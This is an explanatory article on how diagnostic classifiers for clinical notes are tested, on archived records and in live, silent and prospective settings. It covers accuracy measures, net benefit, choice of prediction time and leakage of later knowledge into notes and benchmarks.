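# Testing diagnostic classifiers in live clinical practice, compared with their accuracy on archived records

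## What an archived test and a live test each measure

A diagnostic classifier is software that uses a patient's record to assign the patient, visit or note to a category, such as "diabetes present" or "diabetes absent". Many classifiers work on clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write, because notes often contain diagnoses missing from the coded part of the record. *Web-based Real-Time Case Finding for the Population Health Management of Patients* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier run on a year of notes in Maine, where a statewide exchange pools medical records. The classifier flagged 5,756 people without a diabetes diagnosis code as diabetic, in addition to 64,168 people with one. Chart reviewers checked 200 of the 5,756 and confirmed that 183 had diabetes.

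Developers usually report how accurate a classifier is on archived notes. A live test runs the same software on new notes in a working hospital or clinic, and the result is often worse. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score, a summary of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92 on archived notes and between 0.72 and 0.79 over three months of new notes in the same health system. A hospital choosing a classifier often has only the archived score, and needs more evidence to judge how the classifier will perform in live care.

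### How software gets from a note to an answer

The oldest method uses software to flag notes that contain words from a list, such as "diabetes" or "metformin". A simple word search can wrongly flag notes with sentences like "the patient denied diabetes" or "his mother had diabetes", so developers add rules for negation and family history. Zheng and colleagues deleted every passage that contained such wording. They then turned the remaining text into 100 features, including 72 clinical terms and 20 drugs, and trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose votes are pooled) to convert the features into a score.

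Neural networks learn from labelled examples which patterns of words go with which answer, so they don't need a hand-made list. *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* compared eight such models at identifying patients who had improved on antidepressants, which no laboratory test records. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of general text and then direct them with written instructions, so a team may need labelled notes only to refine the instructions and check the answers. The system that Gallifant and colleagues built makes several calls to such a model for each note. One call sorts the text by organ, others check three times whether a side effect is present, and another settles any disagreement. The system then assesses how severe the event was and whether the clinician attributed it to the drug.

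Word lists are still in use. In *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 47 studies of software that searches notes for opioid harms. Of these, 19 used rules, 18 used machine learning or neural networks, and 10 used newer language models. Gallifant and colleagues also tested a list of 779 terms, which matched or beat some of their language-model set-ups at simple detection but could not grade severity.

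Testing any of these methods requires an archive of past notes, each labelled with the right answer. Gallifant and colleagues had 289 notes from 100 patient encounters. They used 26 to refine their instructions and kept 263 for the test. People who knew the field labelled the notes, and an oncologist settled the hard cases. Other teams save that labour by using billing codes as the answer, or a stand-in such as whether the patient received naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. Either way, accuracy on an archive means agreement with the labels the team chose.

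### One table of 1,000 patients

Suppose a classifier processes the notes of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition. It flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 patients without it.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the condition, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier flags, is 45 in 50, or 90%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier does not flag, is 855 in 950, also 90%.

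A doctor who receives a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 45/140, or 32%, so about two flags in three are false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of the condition, is 855/860, or 99.4%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 95% of all the patients tested were free of the condition. Both predictive values change with prevalence, so these figures apply to a group in which one patient in twenty has the condition.

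*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes sensitivity and specificity as conditional on the patient's true state, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction, and predictive values as conditional on the classifier's answer, which the clinician has. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients the classifier gets right, is the least helpful figure here. It is 900/1,000, or 90%, but software that never flagged anybody would score 95%.

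### Thresholds, AUROC, calibration and F1

Most classifiers produce a score, and the table depends on the chosen threshold, the score above which the software flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Zheng and colleagues set theirs at 0.618 because they wanted at least 90% of flags to be right. Diagnosis codes already caught most people with diabetes, so the researchers could accept missing some of the rest, and the classifier found only 62 of 100 cases in their archived test. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should always come from medical consequences like these. Acting at a 10% risk, for example, means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

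The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a classifier ranks patients, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it doesn't measure how many false alarms a ward will get at the threshold it uses, or whether predicted risks match the actual rates of the condition. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

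Such a division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. When Van Calster and colleagues analysed ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Good calibration alone is not enough, because software that gave all 1,000 patients in the table above a risk of 5% would be right on average but useless for telling them apart.

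F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. For the table it is (2 × 45) / (2 × 45 + 95 + 5), or 0.47. The formula omits the 855 patients whom the classifier correctly identified as not having the condition, so F1 would still be 0.47 if there were 85,500 of them. If F1 is instead calculated for identifying people without the condition, it is 0.94. Some researchers report the average of the two, here 0.71. Gallifant and colleagues did so for their archived 0.92. That figure covers only whether a current side effect was present, while the live figures also include judgements about cause and certainty. Some of the fall from 0.92 may therefore come from how the scores were calculated. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in patients and in documentation, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

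Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should come out best when the predicted probabilities are correct, and it should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both. F1 and accuracy also got worse after they corrected ADNEX's miscalibrated risks. They recommend judging usefulness by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by the harm they do, from correct flags. At a 10% threshold a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct flag, so the net benefit for the table is 0.045 − 0.095/9, or about 0.034. Flagging nobody gives 0, and flagging everybody gives −0.056.

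*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI and found that only about 16% included clinical indicators such as predictive values or calibration.

### The ladder of tests

A research team can produce that table in several settings, and what the numbers mean depends on the setting. The easiest is a held-out test, in which the team trains the classifier on some of an archive's notes and tests it on the others. A good result shows that the classifier learned patterns that hold beyond the notes it trained on. This test cannot detect a weakness that the whole archive shares, such as one hospital's note templates or a skewed choice of patients.

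Testing on a later period removes part of that problem. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* describes a model for predicting success in fertility treatment that its developers trained on 6,166 treatment cycles from 2019 to 2022 and tested on 1,607 from 2023 and the first half of 2024. This kind of test can show whether a model still performs well as patients and practice change. But all of those cycles had complete data for the model's eight inputs, and a clinic using the model halfway through a patient's treatment may not have them all.

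Testing a classifier at another hospital measures whether it still works on different patients and on notes written by different clinicians. Zheng and colleagues trained on notes from 17 facilities and tested on notes from 18 others, where 62 of the 65 patients the software flagged had diabetes. These were still archived notes, and Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* that no test on old data can establish whether the inputs are available at the point of care or whether clinicians will use the answer. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the tests should match the planned use: a tool for one institution needs testing on local data and on data from a later period, then a silent trial, and testing elsewhere becomes important when other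 institutions want to adopt it.

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live records while clinicians work as usual without seeing its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it. A hospital learns from the trial whether notes arrive on time, how often inputs are missing and how many alerts a day the threshold would generate, but it may learn little about accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations, and far fewer of them reported checking the output against the clinical truth on site than reported technical scores. Gallifant and colleagues did check the output, using labels that people assigned to all 884 notes, though only the first 102 notes had two readers. Their study did not examine what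 happened to the patients.

In a prospective accuracy study, researchers enrol patients as they arrive and test each one with both the classifier and a reference standard, the method they chose beforehand for deciding who truly has the condition. This gives the most trustworthy 2 × 2 table for the patients the hospital means to serve, but the table can only be as accurate as the reference standard. *How to avoid describing your radiological research study incorrectly* (Halligan, Kenis and colleagues, 2020) notes that a new test which is better than the existing standard will look worse when researchers score it against that standard. Even a flawless table doesn't show whether any doctor would act on the classifier's flags.

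Only an impact study can show whether a classifier changes care or patients' health, because it lets clinicians see the output and compares results with and without it. What such a study measures depends heavily on who sees the output and what they use it for. In the last phase of their work, Gallifant and colleagues randomised the order in which 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with every current severity grade correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. The notes came from the archive and the staff were collecting research data, so the trial measured help with paperwork, not effects on treatment. Impact studies are also a poor way to measure accuracy. Halligan and colleagues explain that each patient in a randomised trial usually gets only one of the tests, so only patients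 for whom the tests would disagree add information, and the trial has to be very large.

Few classifiers reach the later stages of testing. Deng and colleagues cite a count of nearly 250,000 publications on new clinical prediction models by 2024. In one sample of 10,462 algorithms, fewer than 1% had a reported test on outside data. A 2024 review found 86 randomised trials of clinical machine learning, most of them at a single centre and many measuring diagnostic performance instead of benefit to patients. These counts come from reviews with different scopes, so dividing one by another would not give a meaningful rate.

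### What "prospective" can mean

Readers often cannot tell from the word "prospective" in a title how close a study came to a live test. In *COVID Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning Methods*, a review of models that predict deaths from COVID-19, "prospective validation" means any test on patients from a later period, including patients whose outcomes were already on file. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney failure, treats "a prospective or temporally separate dataset" as a single category. The fertility researchers were more careful, writing that their later-period split was meant "to emulate prospective clinical deployment".

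STARD 2015, the reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, provides the standard definition of a prospective study, in which researchers plan data collection before the index test (the test under study) and the reference standard are performed. In a retrospective study, they plan it afterwards. *Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported* reproduces the item. The timing matters because, as *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains, researchers who plan afterwards have to work from existing records, where some eligible patients are missing and some entries are ambiguous. The definition suits software less well than a blood test, because a team can write a protocol today, run a classifier tomorrow on notes from 2019 and have experts label them next week. That study would count as prospective even though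 the notes are years old. Halligan and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires researchers to plan *recruitment* before anyone has measured the patients' characteristics, tests or outcomes.

The Maine study shows how the label "prospective" can mix live use with testing on collected records. Zheng and colleagues ran their classifier online in the exchange's working system. For the figures they call prospective, however, they gathered the notes from July 2013 to June 2014 and drew 200 patients with diabetes and 1,000 without for chart review. The classifier found 136 of the 200, and 136 of its 151 flags were right, a positive predictive value of 90.1%, compared with 95.4% in the earlier archived test. Because the researchers set the ratio of one diabetic patient to five others, the 90.1% applies to their sample, not to the population of Maine. Their separate check of 200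 flagged patients, of whom 183 were confirmed, comes closer to what a doctor there would have seen.

A reader can usually tell an archived test from a live one by comparing the date the clinician wrote the note with the date the classifier scored it. If the dates are months apart, the test was archived, even if the study's title suggests otherwise. If they match, the reader still has to find out whether anyone saw the score. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against taking a "prospective" label as evidence of benefit when the system only ran alongside care and influenced no decision.

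## Stating the decision the classifier is meant to change

A classifier helps patients only if somebody acts differently because of its result. Before testing one, a hospital needs to write down which decision the result should change, because that decision determines how accurate the classifier must be. Researchers rarely do this. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, of which only 12% reported a statistical test of any hypothesis related to the study's aims.

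### A vague statement and a testable one

"The classifier detects diabetes from clinical notes" is a vague statement. It would be true of software that found diabetes only in people who already take insulin for it. For the same software, an imaginary clinic could write this instead:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is tested? | Adults with a routine appointment and no diabetes diagnosis or diabetes drug on record |
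| At what moment? | Midnight before the appointment |
| From which notes? | Every note that clinicians signed in the two years before that midnight |
| Who sees the answer? | The doctor, on the appointment screen |
| What may the doctor do next? | Order an HbA1c test, a blood test of average sugar over about three months |
| What would happen without the classifier? | The doctor would order HbA1c for whichever patients seemed to need it |

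Each row prevents a test that would make the classifier look better than it is. The first excludes patients whose notes already discuss their diabetes, and the third excludes the note in which the doctor records the diagnosis. The last row provides a comparison with the testing doctors already do. If they already test nearly everyone with undiagnosed diabetes, even a very accurate classifier changes little.

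The table builds on questions that Korevaar and colleagues recommend asking about any test: what the condition is, who the patients are, where the test will take place, and which other tests come before or after it. The first question can be harder to answer than it looks, because archives often hold a convenient substitute for the condition. *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission* covers a Polish classifier that predicts from the first triage notes whether a patient will be admitted. Adding the text raised its AUROC from 0.763 to 0.835. But admission also depends on free beds and local referral habits, so the researchers caution that predicting it is different from detecting deterioration. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists a more harmful substitution among 28 deployments of AI. A health system's software used cost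 in place of medical need, so too few Black patients were enrolled.

### Triage, replacement and addition

Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, defined three roles for a new test. A triage test comes before an existing test and determines who gets it, a replacement test replaces an existing test, and an add-on test comes after an existing test. Korevaar and colleagues add a fourth role for tests that open a new route to treatment, such as a screening test for a condition that nobody currently screens for.

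The classifier's role determines which error matters most. The diabetes classifier is a triage test for HbA1c, so a patient it misses may not get the blood test, whereas a false alarm leads to one unnecessary blood draw. Triage therefore usually needs high sensitivity, and modest specificity can be enough. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and 30% specificity, which would spare 30% of people without the condition further testing while missing one in every 1,000 people who have it.

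*Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD*, a small study of referrals for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), had this pattern. Triage screened out 19 of 48 people and sent the other 29 for full assessment. Specificity was only 45.2%, but the triage caught everyone who turned out to have ADHD. However, the percentages imply that only six people had ADHD, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%, so the study is too small to show that the triage is safe.

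A triage test doesn't always need high sensitivity. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests and found that when laboratory tests are scarce, a triage test with high specificity finds more cases. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are infected and the laboratory can run 100 tests. Testing people at random finds about 10 cases. A triage test with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity flags 540 people, but the laboratory can test only 100 of them and finds about 17 cases. A triage test with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags only 78 people, so the laboratory can test them all and finds 60 cases.

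A replacement test should normally match the old test on both sensitivity and specificity. Korevaar and colleagues argue that it should be substantially more accurate if it costs more. An add-on test often comes just before treatment, when a false positive can lead to surgery or a toxic drug, so it generally needs higher specificity than a triage test.

With an add-on, the team must also decide how to combine the results. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* distinguishes an "or" rule, under which one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, from an "and" rule, under which every test must be positive. An "or" rule catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The Maine researchers in effect used an "or" rule when they looked for people with diabetes by diagnosis code or by classifier.

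*Systematic review of the effects of care provided* includes 27 impact studies of diagnostic prediction rules. Eleven tested a rule as a replacement, 12 as an add-on and 3 as triage, and one tested both replacement and add-on. In 25 of the 27, the rule came with a recommendation for treatment, further testing or where the patient should go next.

### One patient, three prediction times

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with a fever and confusion, and a classifier checks his record for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At triage, the record contains a nurse's two-line note, and a flag could move him up the queue. After 24 hours, it contains blood results, a doctor's list of possible causes and perhaps a record of antibiotics, and a flag could prompt a second opinion. At discharge, it contains a summary that includes the diagnosis, and a flag could help only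 with billing or research. These are different tasks, and the classifier's accuracy differs for each. The patients differ too, since many people with minor illnesses go home within 24 hours.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients as they stood at triage, at the emergency physician's assessment and at admission. The model named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1%, 72.4% and 81.6% of cases, and the better physician did so in 55.3%, 61.8% and 78.9%. The model's lead therefore shrank from about 12 points at triage to under 3 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often about who goes first, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that a correct diagnosis is not the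 same as a good decision on any of these.

More information can also make a classifier more prone to one kind of error. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* tested the model with three levels of clinical detail, asking whether each patient needed admission. From the first level to the third, sensitivity rose from 76.9% to 91.9% and overall accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%, but the number of patients the model correctly chose to send home fell from 27 of 48 to 10 of 48. A hospital that wanted to free beds would do worse with the third level of detail, despite its higher overall accuracy.

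Testing on completed records can hide how badly software performs before a record is complete. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, asked six language models to assign a triage category at five points in a conversation between nurse and patient. At every point, each model agreed less with the correct category than it did on completed records. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.295 and three clinicians reached 0.887 to 0.929. Software had written 425 of the 475 conversations, so the size of the gap may differ with real patients.

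Many published models have inputs that don't fit their stated moment of use. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* found 12 reports of models meant for use at admission or catheter insertion, and 10 of them relied on inputs that change over time. Developers can remove the late inputs or change the stated moment of use. *An interpretable machine-learning model for post-admission reassessment of bloodstream infection risk* describes its model as a tool for reassessing patients after admission because the inputs include length of stay and sputum cultures. It also reports a separate analysis with only the inputs available at admission.

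### Choosing prediction dates in an archive

In an archive, the team knows how every case ended and has to choose the date on which the classifier is treated as giving its answer. If the team sets this date by counting back a fixed time from an event, such as a death or a diagnosis, it is doing something no clinician could do with a living patient, because the event hasn't happened yet.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, tested how the choice of prediction time affects measured accuracy, using a public archive of intensive care records from Boston. When they trained and tested models on data from 24 hours before death or discharge, the AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.963. For low potassium, predicted 12 hours before each blood test, it was 0.897. They then tested models at regular intervals after admission, as a hospital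 would use them. Models trained by counting back from the event scored 0.831 for death and 0.740 for low potassium, while models trained at times counted from admission scored 0.882 and 0.829. Counting back had made the first test easy, because a patient about to go home looks much healthier than one about to die.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Temporal bias in case-control design*. They trained models to predict childbirth from one month of women's insurance claims, taken three months before delivery, when the women were about six months pregnant. The models did well on other records chosen in the same way, but their performance collapsed when they had to predict from every woman's January claims who would give birth that year. Many of the women who delivered in October, November or December were barely pregnant in January, if at all, and the models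 classified them with high confidence as not going to give birth. A neural network did better than a simpler model on the artificial task but worse on the realistic one.

When a classifier scores patients repeatedly, evaluators must also choose how to count its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a widely used sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff could not see the scores during these stays. One common method takes each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. By this method, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flags were right, or about six false alarms for each true one. When the researchers instead judged each hour's prediction by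 whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of flags were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as some hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

The gap is sometimes narrower. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of four hospital systems in which the same model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when calculated per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. Which figure a hospital needs depends on how staff respond to alerts. If each alert interrupts a doctor, the hospital needs the per-prediction figure. If a nurse reviews each flagged patient once, a per-patient figure better reflects the work, provided the team doesn't use the outcome to choose which scores to count.

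A safe rule is to choose dates that staff could have identified at the time, such as 12 hours after admission or midnight before an appointment. Another option is to pick a random day without using later survival to make the choice, as *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* did for heart failure patients. The hour can also matter. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, a model trained on noon data predicted emergency patients' discharge within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.860 at noon and 0.789 at midnight. Correct dates don't guarantee a fair test, because a note with an early date can contain text that somebody added later, which is a form of leakage.

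### From harms to a threshold

Once the action is clear, the team can work out how likely the condition must be to justify it. If 100 patients each have a 5% risk of undiagnosed diabetes, testing them all finds, on average, 5 cases and gives 95 people an unnecessary blood test. A doctor who considers this only just worthwhile is treating one found case as worth 95/5, or 19, unnecessary tests. In general, if finding a case is worth R unnecessary actions, the threshold probability is 1/(R + 1).

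More burdensome actions call for higher risk thresholds. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not at a lower risk, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A team can apply such a threshold directly to a classifier's scores only if the scores are well calibrated.

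A team can also start from a limit on the number of actions. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for diagnosing strep throat in children, about 35% of whom have it. The researchers wanted a sensitivity of at least 85%, or antibiotics for about 30 of the 35 infected children in every 100. They also wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children, compared with at least 60 in existing practice. That allowed 10 prescriptions among the 65 uninfected children, which required a specificity of about 85%. None of the rules passed. One had estimates above both minimums, but its confidence intervals extended below them.

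Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Korevaar and colleagues warn that, at this threshold, both are often too low for making decisions. The sum also does not account for how common the condition is or how much each type of error matters.

### Calculating net benefit

The formula for net benefit is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

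where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and p the threshold probability. The last term converts false alarms into their equivalent in found cases.

Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have undiagnosed diabetes. The classifier flags 16 of those 20, along with 40 people who don't have diabetes. At a threshold of 5%, p/(1 − p) is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The net benefit is 0.016 − 0.040/19, or about 0.014, which is as good as finding 14 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The maximum possible net benefit here is 0.020. Flagging everyone gives 0.020 − 0.980/19, or about −0.032, and flagging nobody gives 0.

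The clinic's doctors, however, test only some patients. If, among 1,000 patients, they would have ordered HbA1c for 12 people with diabetes and 30 without, their net benefit is 0.012 − 0.030/19, or about 0.010. Replacing their judgement with the classifier would then be equivalent to finding only 3 or 4 extra cases per 1,000 patients.

Net benefit can resolve a comparison when other measures do not. *Decision curve analysis* cites two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, one with an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, the other with an AUROC of 0.61. A clinician cannot determine from AUROC or calibration alone which model to use, or whether to use either.

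### Objections to net benefit

The most basic objection is that nobody knows the harms. In *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, researchers argue that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Defenders reply that clinicians weigh the two whenever they decide whether to order a test, and that the formula needs only their ratio. A team can also calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds, which produces a decision curve. For the diabetes classifier:

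| Threshold | Unnecessary tests worth accepting per case found | Classifier | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.014 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.012 | −0.089 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.006 | −0.225 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.001 | −0.400 |

With these flags, the classifier beats both flagging everyone and flagging nobody at any threshold between about 0.4% and 29%. Doctors who disagree about the harms of a blood test could still agree to use the classifier if their thresholds all fell within that range. If some fell outside it, the calculation would not settle the matter. The team should choose the range of thresholds before seeing results, because otherwise it could report only those at which its classifier looks good. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, specified 5% to 30% in advance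 for referring a sample to an expert.

Patients also differ in what they fear, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* acknowledges. Evaluating the classifier across a range of thresholds shows whether it would suit most of them, but an on-screen alert uses a single threshold for everybody. Where preferences vary widely, showing the doctor and patient the estimated risk may work better than an alert.

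Small samples also make net benefit uncertain. With only 20 cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value from about 58% to 92%. Some statisticians therefore want confidence intervals and significance tests for net benefit. Decision theorists reply that a clinic has to do something in the meantime, and should choose the option with the best expected result even if the difference isn't statistically significant. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, especially when adopting the classifier would be expensive or hard to reverse.

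Net benefit can also be badly wrong when the archive has an artificial mix of patients. If a team tested the same classifier on 500 people with diabetes and 500 without, it would flag about 400 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the calculated net benefit would be 0.40 instead of 0.014. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a correction for one such design, weighting the sampled patients so that they represent the population they came from. For the clinic, each person with diabetes would count for 20/500 and each person without it for 980/500.

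## Checking archived notes for information written after the diagnosis

Even if a team chooses a sensible prediction time, its test can be unfair because the archived notes may contain facts that nobody knew at that time. Leakage occurs when a classifier receives information during a test that would be missing at the prediction time in real use. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage, distinguishes two types. In look-ahead leakage, an input was recorded after the prediction time, such as a later laboratory result. In target leakage, an input gives away the answer, such as a billing code or a drug that follows from the diagnosis. Both are harder to find in free text than in a table of results, because a single sentence can contain either.

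### How later knowledge gets into an archived note

The most obvious source is the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they know what was wrong. It normally names the diagnosis and the treatment. A classifier that uses it to detect pneumonia at admission is only repeating a diagnosis the doctor recorded later.

Most teams know to remove discharge summaries, but similar information can remain elsewhere in the record. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. Its developers used MIMIC-IV, a public archive of records from one American medical centre. They excluded diagnosis codes, which have no timestamp in the archive and which staff typically assign at discharge. In a second check, they found that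 an earlier version of the model had received each patient's total length of stay in intensive care, which is unknown until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with more deaths, so they replaced all their earlier results.

Even when every note is dated, the date may not show when the text was written. Suppose a doctor sees a patient at 9 a.m. on 3 March, signs the note at 6 p.m., and on 5 March adds a line saying that a biopsy showed lymphoma. An archive may store all of this as one note dated 3 March, the day of the visit. If a test sets the prediction time at noon on 3 March and selects notes by visit date, the classifier will see the biopsy result two days early. The test would be unfair even without the added line, because the doctor signed the note six hours after the prediction time.

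Other entries have the right date but reveal what a clinician already suspected. Doctors order blood cultures when they think a patient may have a bloodstream infection, so a classifier can learn to associate a culture order with sepsis. The order would also be available in live use, so this is not look-ahead leakage, but a warning after the order only repeats what the doctor already suspects. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends evaluating this dependence separately. Freezing the record as it stood at the prediction time can prevent look-ahead leakage, but it does not remove the culture order.

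Doctors often begin a note by pasting in the previous one, which can copy a diagnosis from an old visit into a note that the team believes came before any diagnosis. Copying also produces nearly identical notes for the same patient. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can do well by matching passages from its training data. Putting all of a patient's notes in the same set prevents this.

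Hindsight is hardest to detect when it affects only the choice of details in a note. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) illustrates this with two invented accounts of one hospital admission. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of hypertension and osteoarthritis. The summary written after her stay describes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. It never names gastrointestinal bleeding, but a doctor would think of it at once. A reader can't tell from the text whether she mentioned the stools when she arrived or the summary's writer picked out those details because the bleeding had since come to light.

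### The MIMIC-IV hindsight audit

Zhu and colleagues set out to measure how much this matters in benchmarks that test language models as diagnosticians. In these benchmarks, a model reads a short case, requests tests, receives the results and names a diagnosis. The builders cannot re-examine real patients, so they usually write the case from the discharge summary. If the model requests a test that the patient never had, separate software called a simulator makes up a result, and the builders often give the simulator the final diagnosis. Hindsight could therefore enter through the case text, the diagnosis given to the simulator, or the rest of the completed record given to the simulator.

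The researchers took 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering the 50 most common groups of diagnoses after excluding injuries and mental disorders. They trained statistical models to identify the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied those models to simulated results. If the simulators were leaking the diagnosis, their results should have pointed to it more strongly than real ones, but they did not in any of the tests. Telling a simulator the diagnosis raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and giving it the rest of the record had only a small effect. However, the researchers tested only laboratory results, and a simulator that writes imaging reports in free text has more ways to hint at the diagnosis. In 175 cases of conditions that doctors usually establish from laboratory tests, one diagnosing model also scored 4 points higher when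 the simulator had the completed record and the diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and main reason for coming to hospital.

The case text made a much larger difference. Four language models read different accounts of the same 1,053 admissions and chose among the 50 groups. Random guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
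|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record plus earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

A filter like those benchmark builders use had already rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but nearly half of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. When the researchers deleted such words from every version, accuracy fell by a similar amount in each, and the summary's lead over the triage record changed only from 14.2 to 14.8 points. The remaining clues included terms that a list of diagnosis names omits, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for an obstructed bowel.

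Zhu and colleagues found this gap while exploring the data, after their planned tests of the simulators had failed to show leakage. They therefore wrote down a decision rule before repeating the comparison on 1,091 other patients, where the summary led by 11.1 points and the discharge history by 18.1. Rewriting the triage record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the discharge history's lead shrank to 7.1 points when one of the models received differently worded instructions.

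The researchers call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because the triage record is a poor substitute for what a doctor learns on arrival. MIMIC-IV contains no note written by the emergency doctor at the time. A doctor who met the woman with weakness would have asked questions, and a model using that doctor's note might have beaten 25.4% without any information from after the diagnosis. If it had reached 35%, hindsight would account for about 5 of the 14 points between the triage record and the summary, and history-taking for the other 9 or so. If it had reached only 27%, hindsight would account for nearly 13. The data in MIMIC-IV cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

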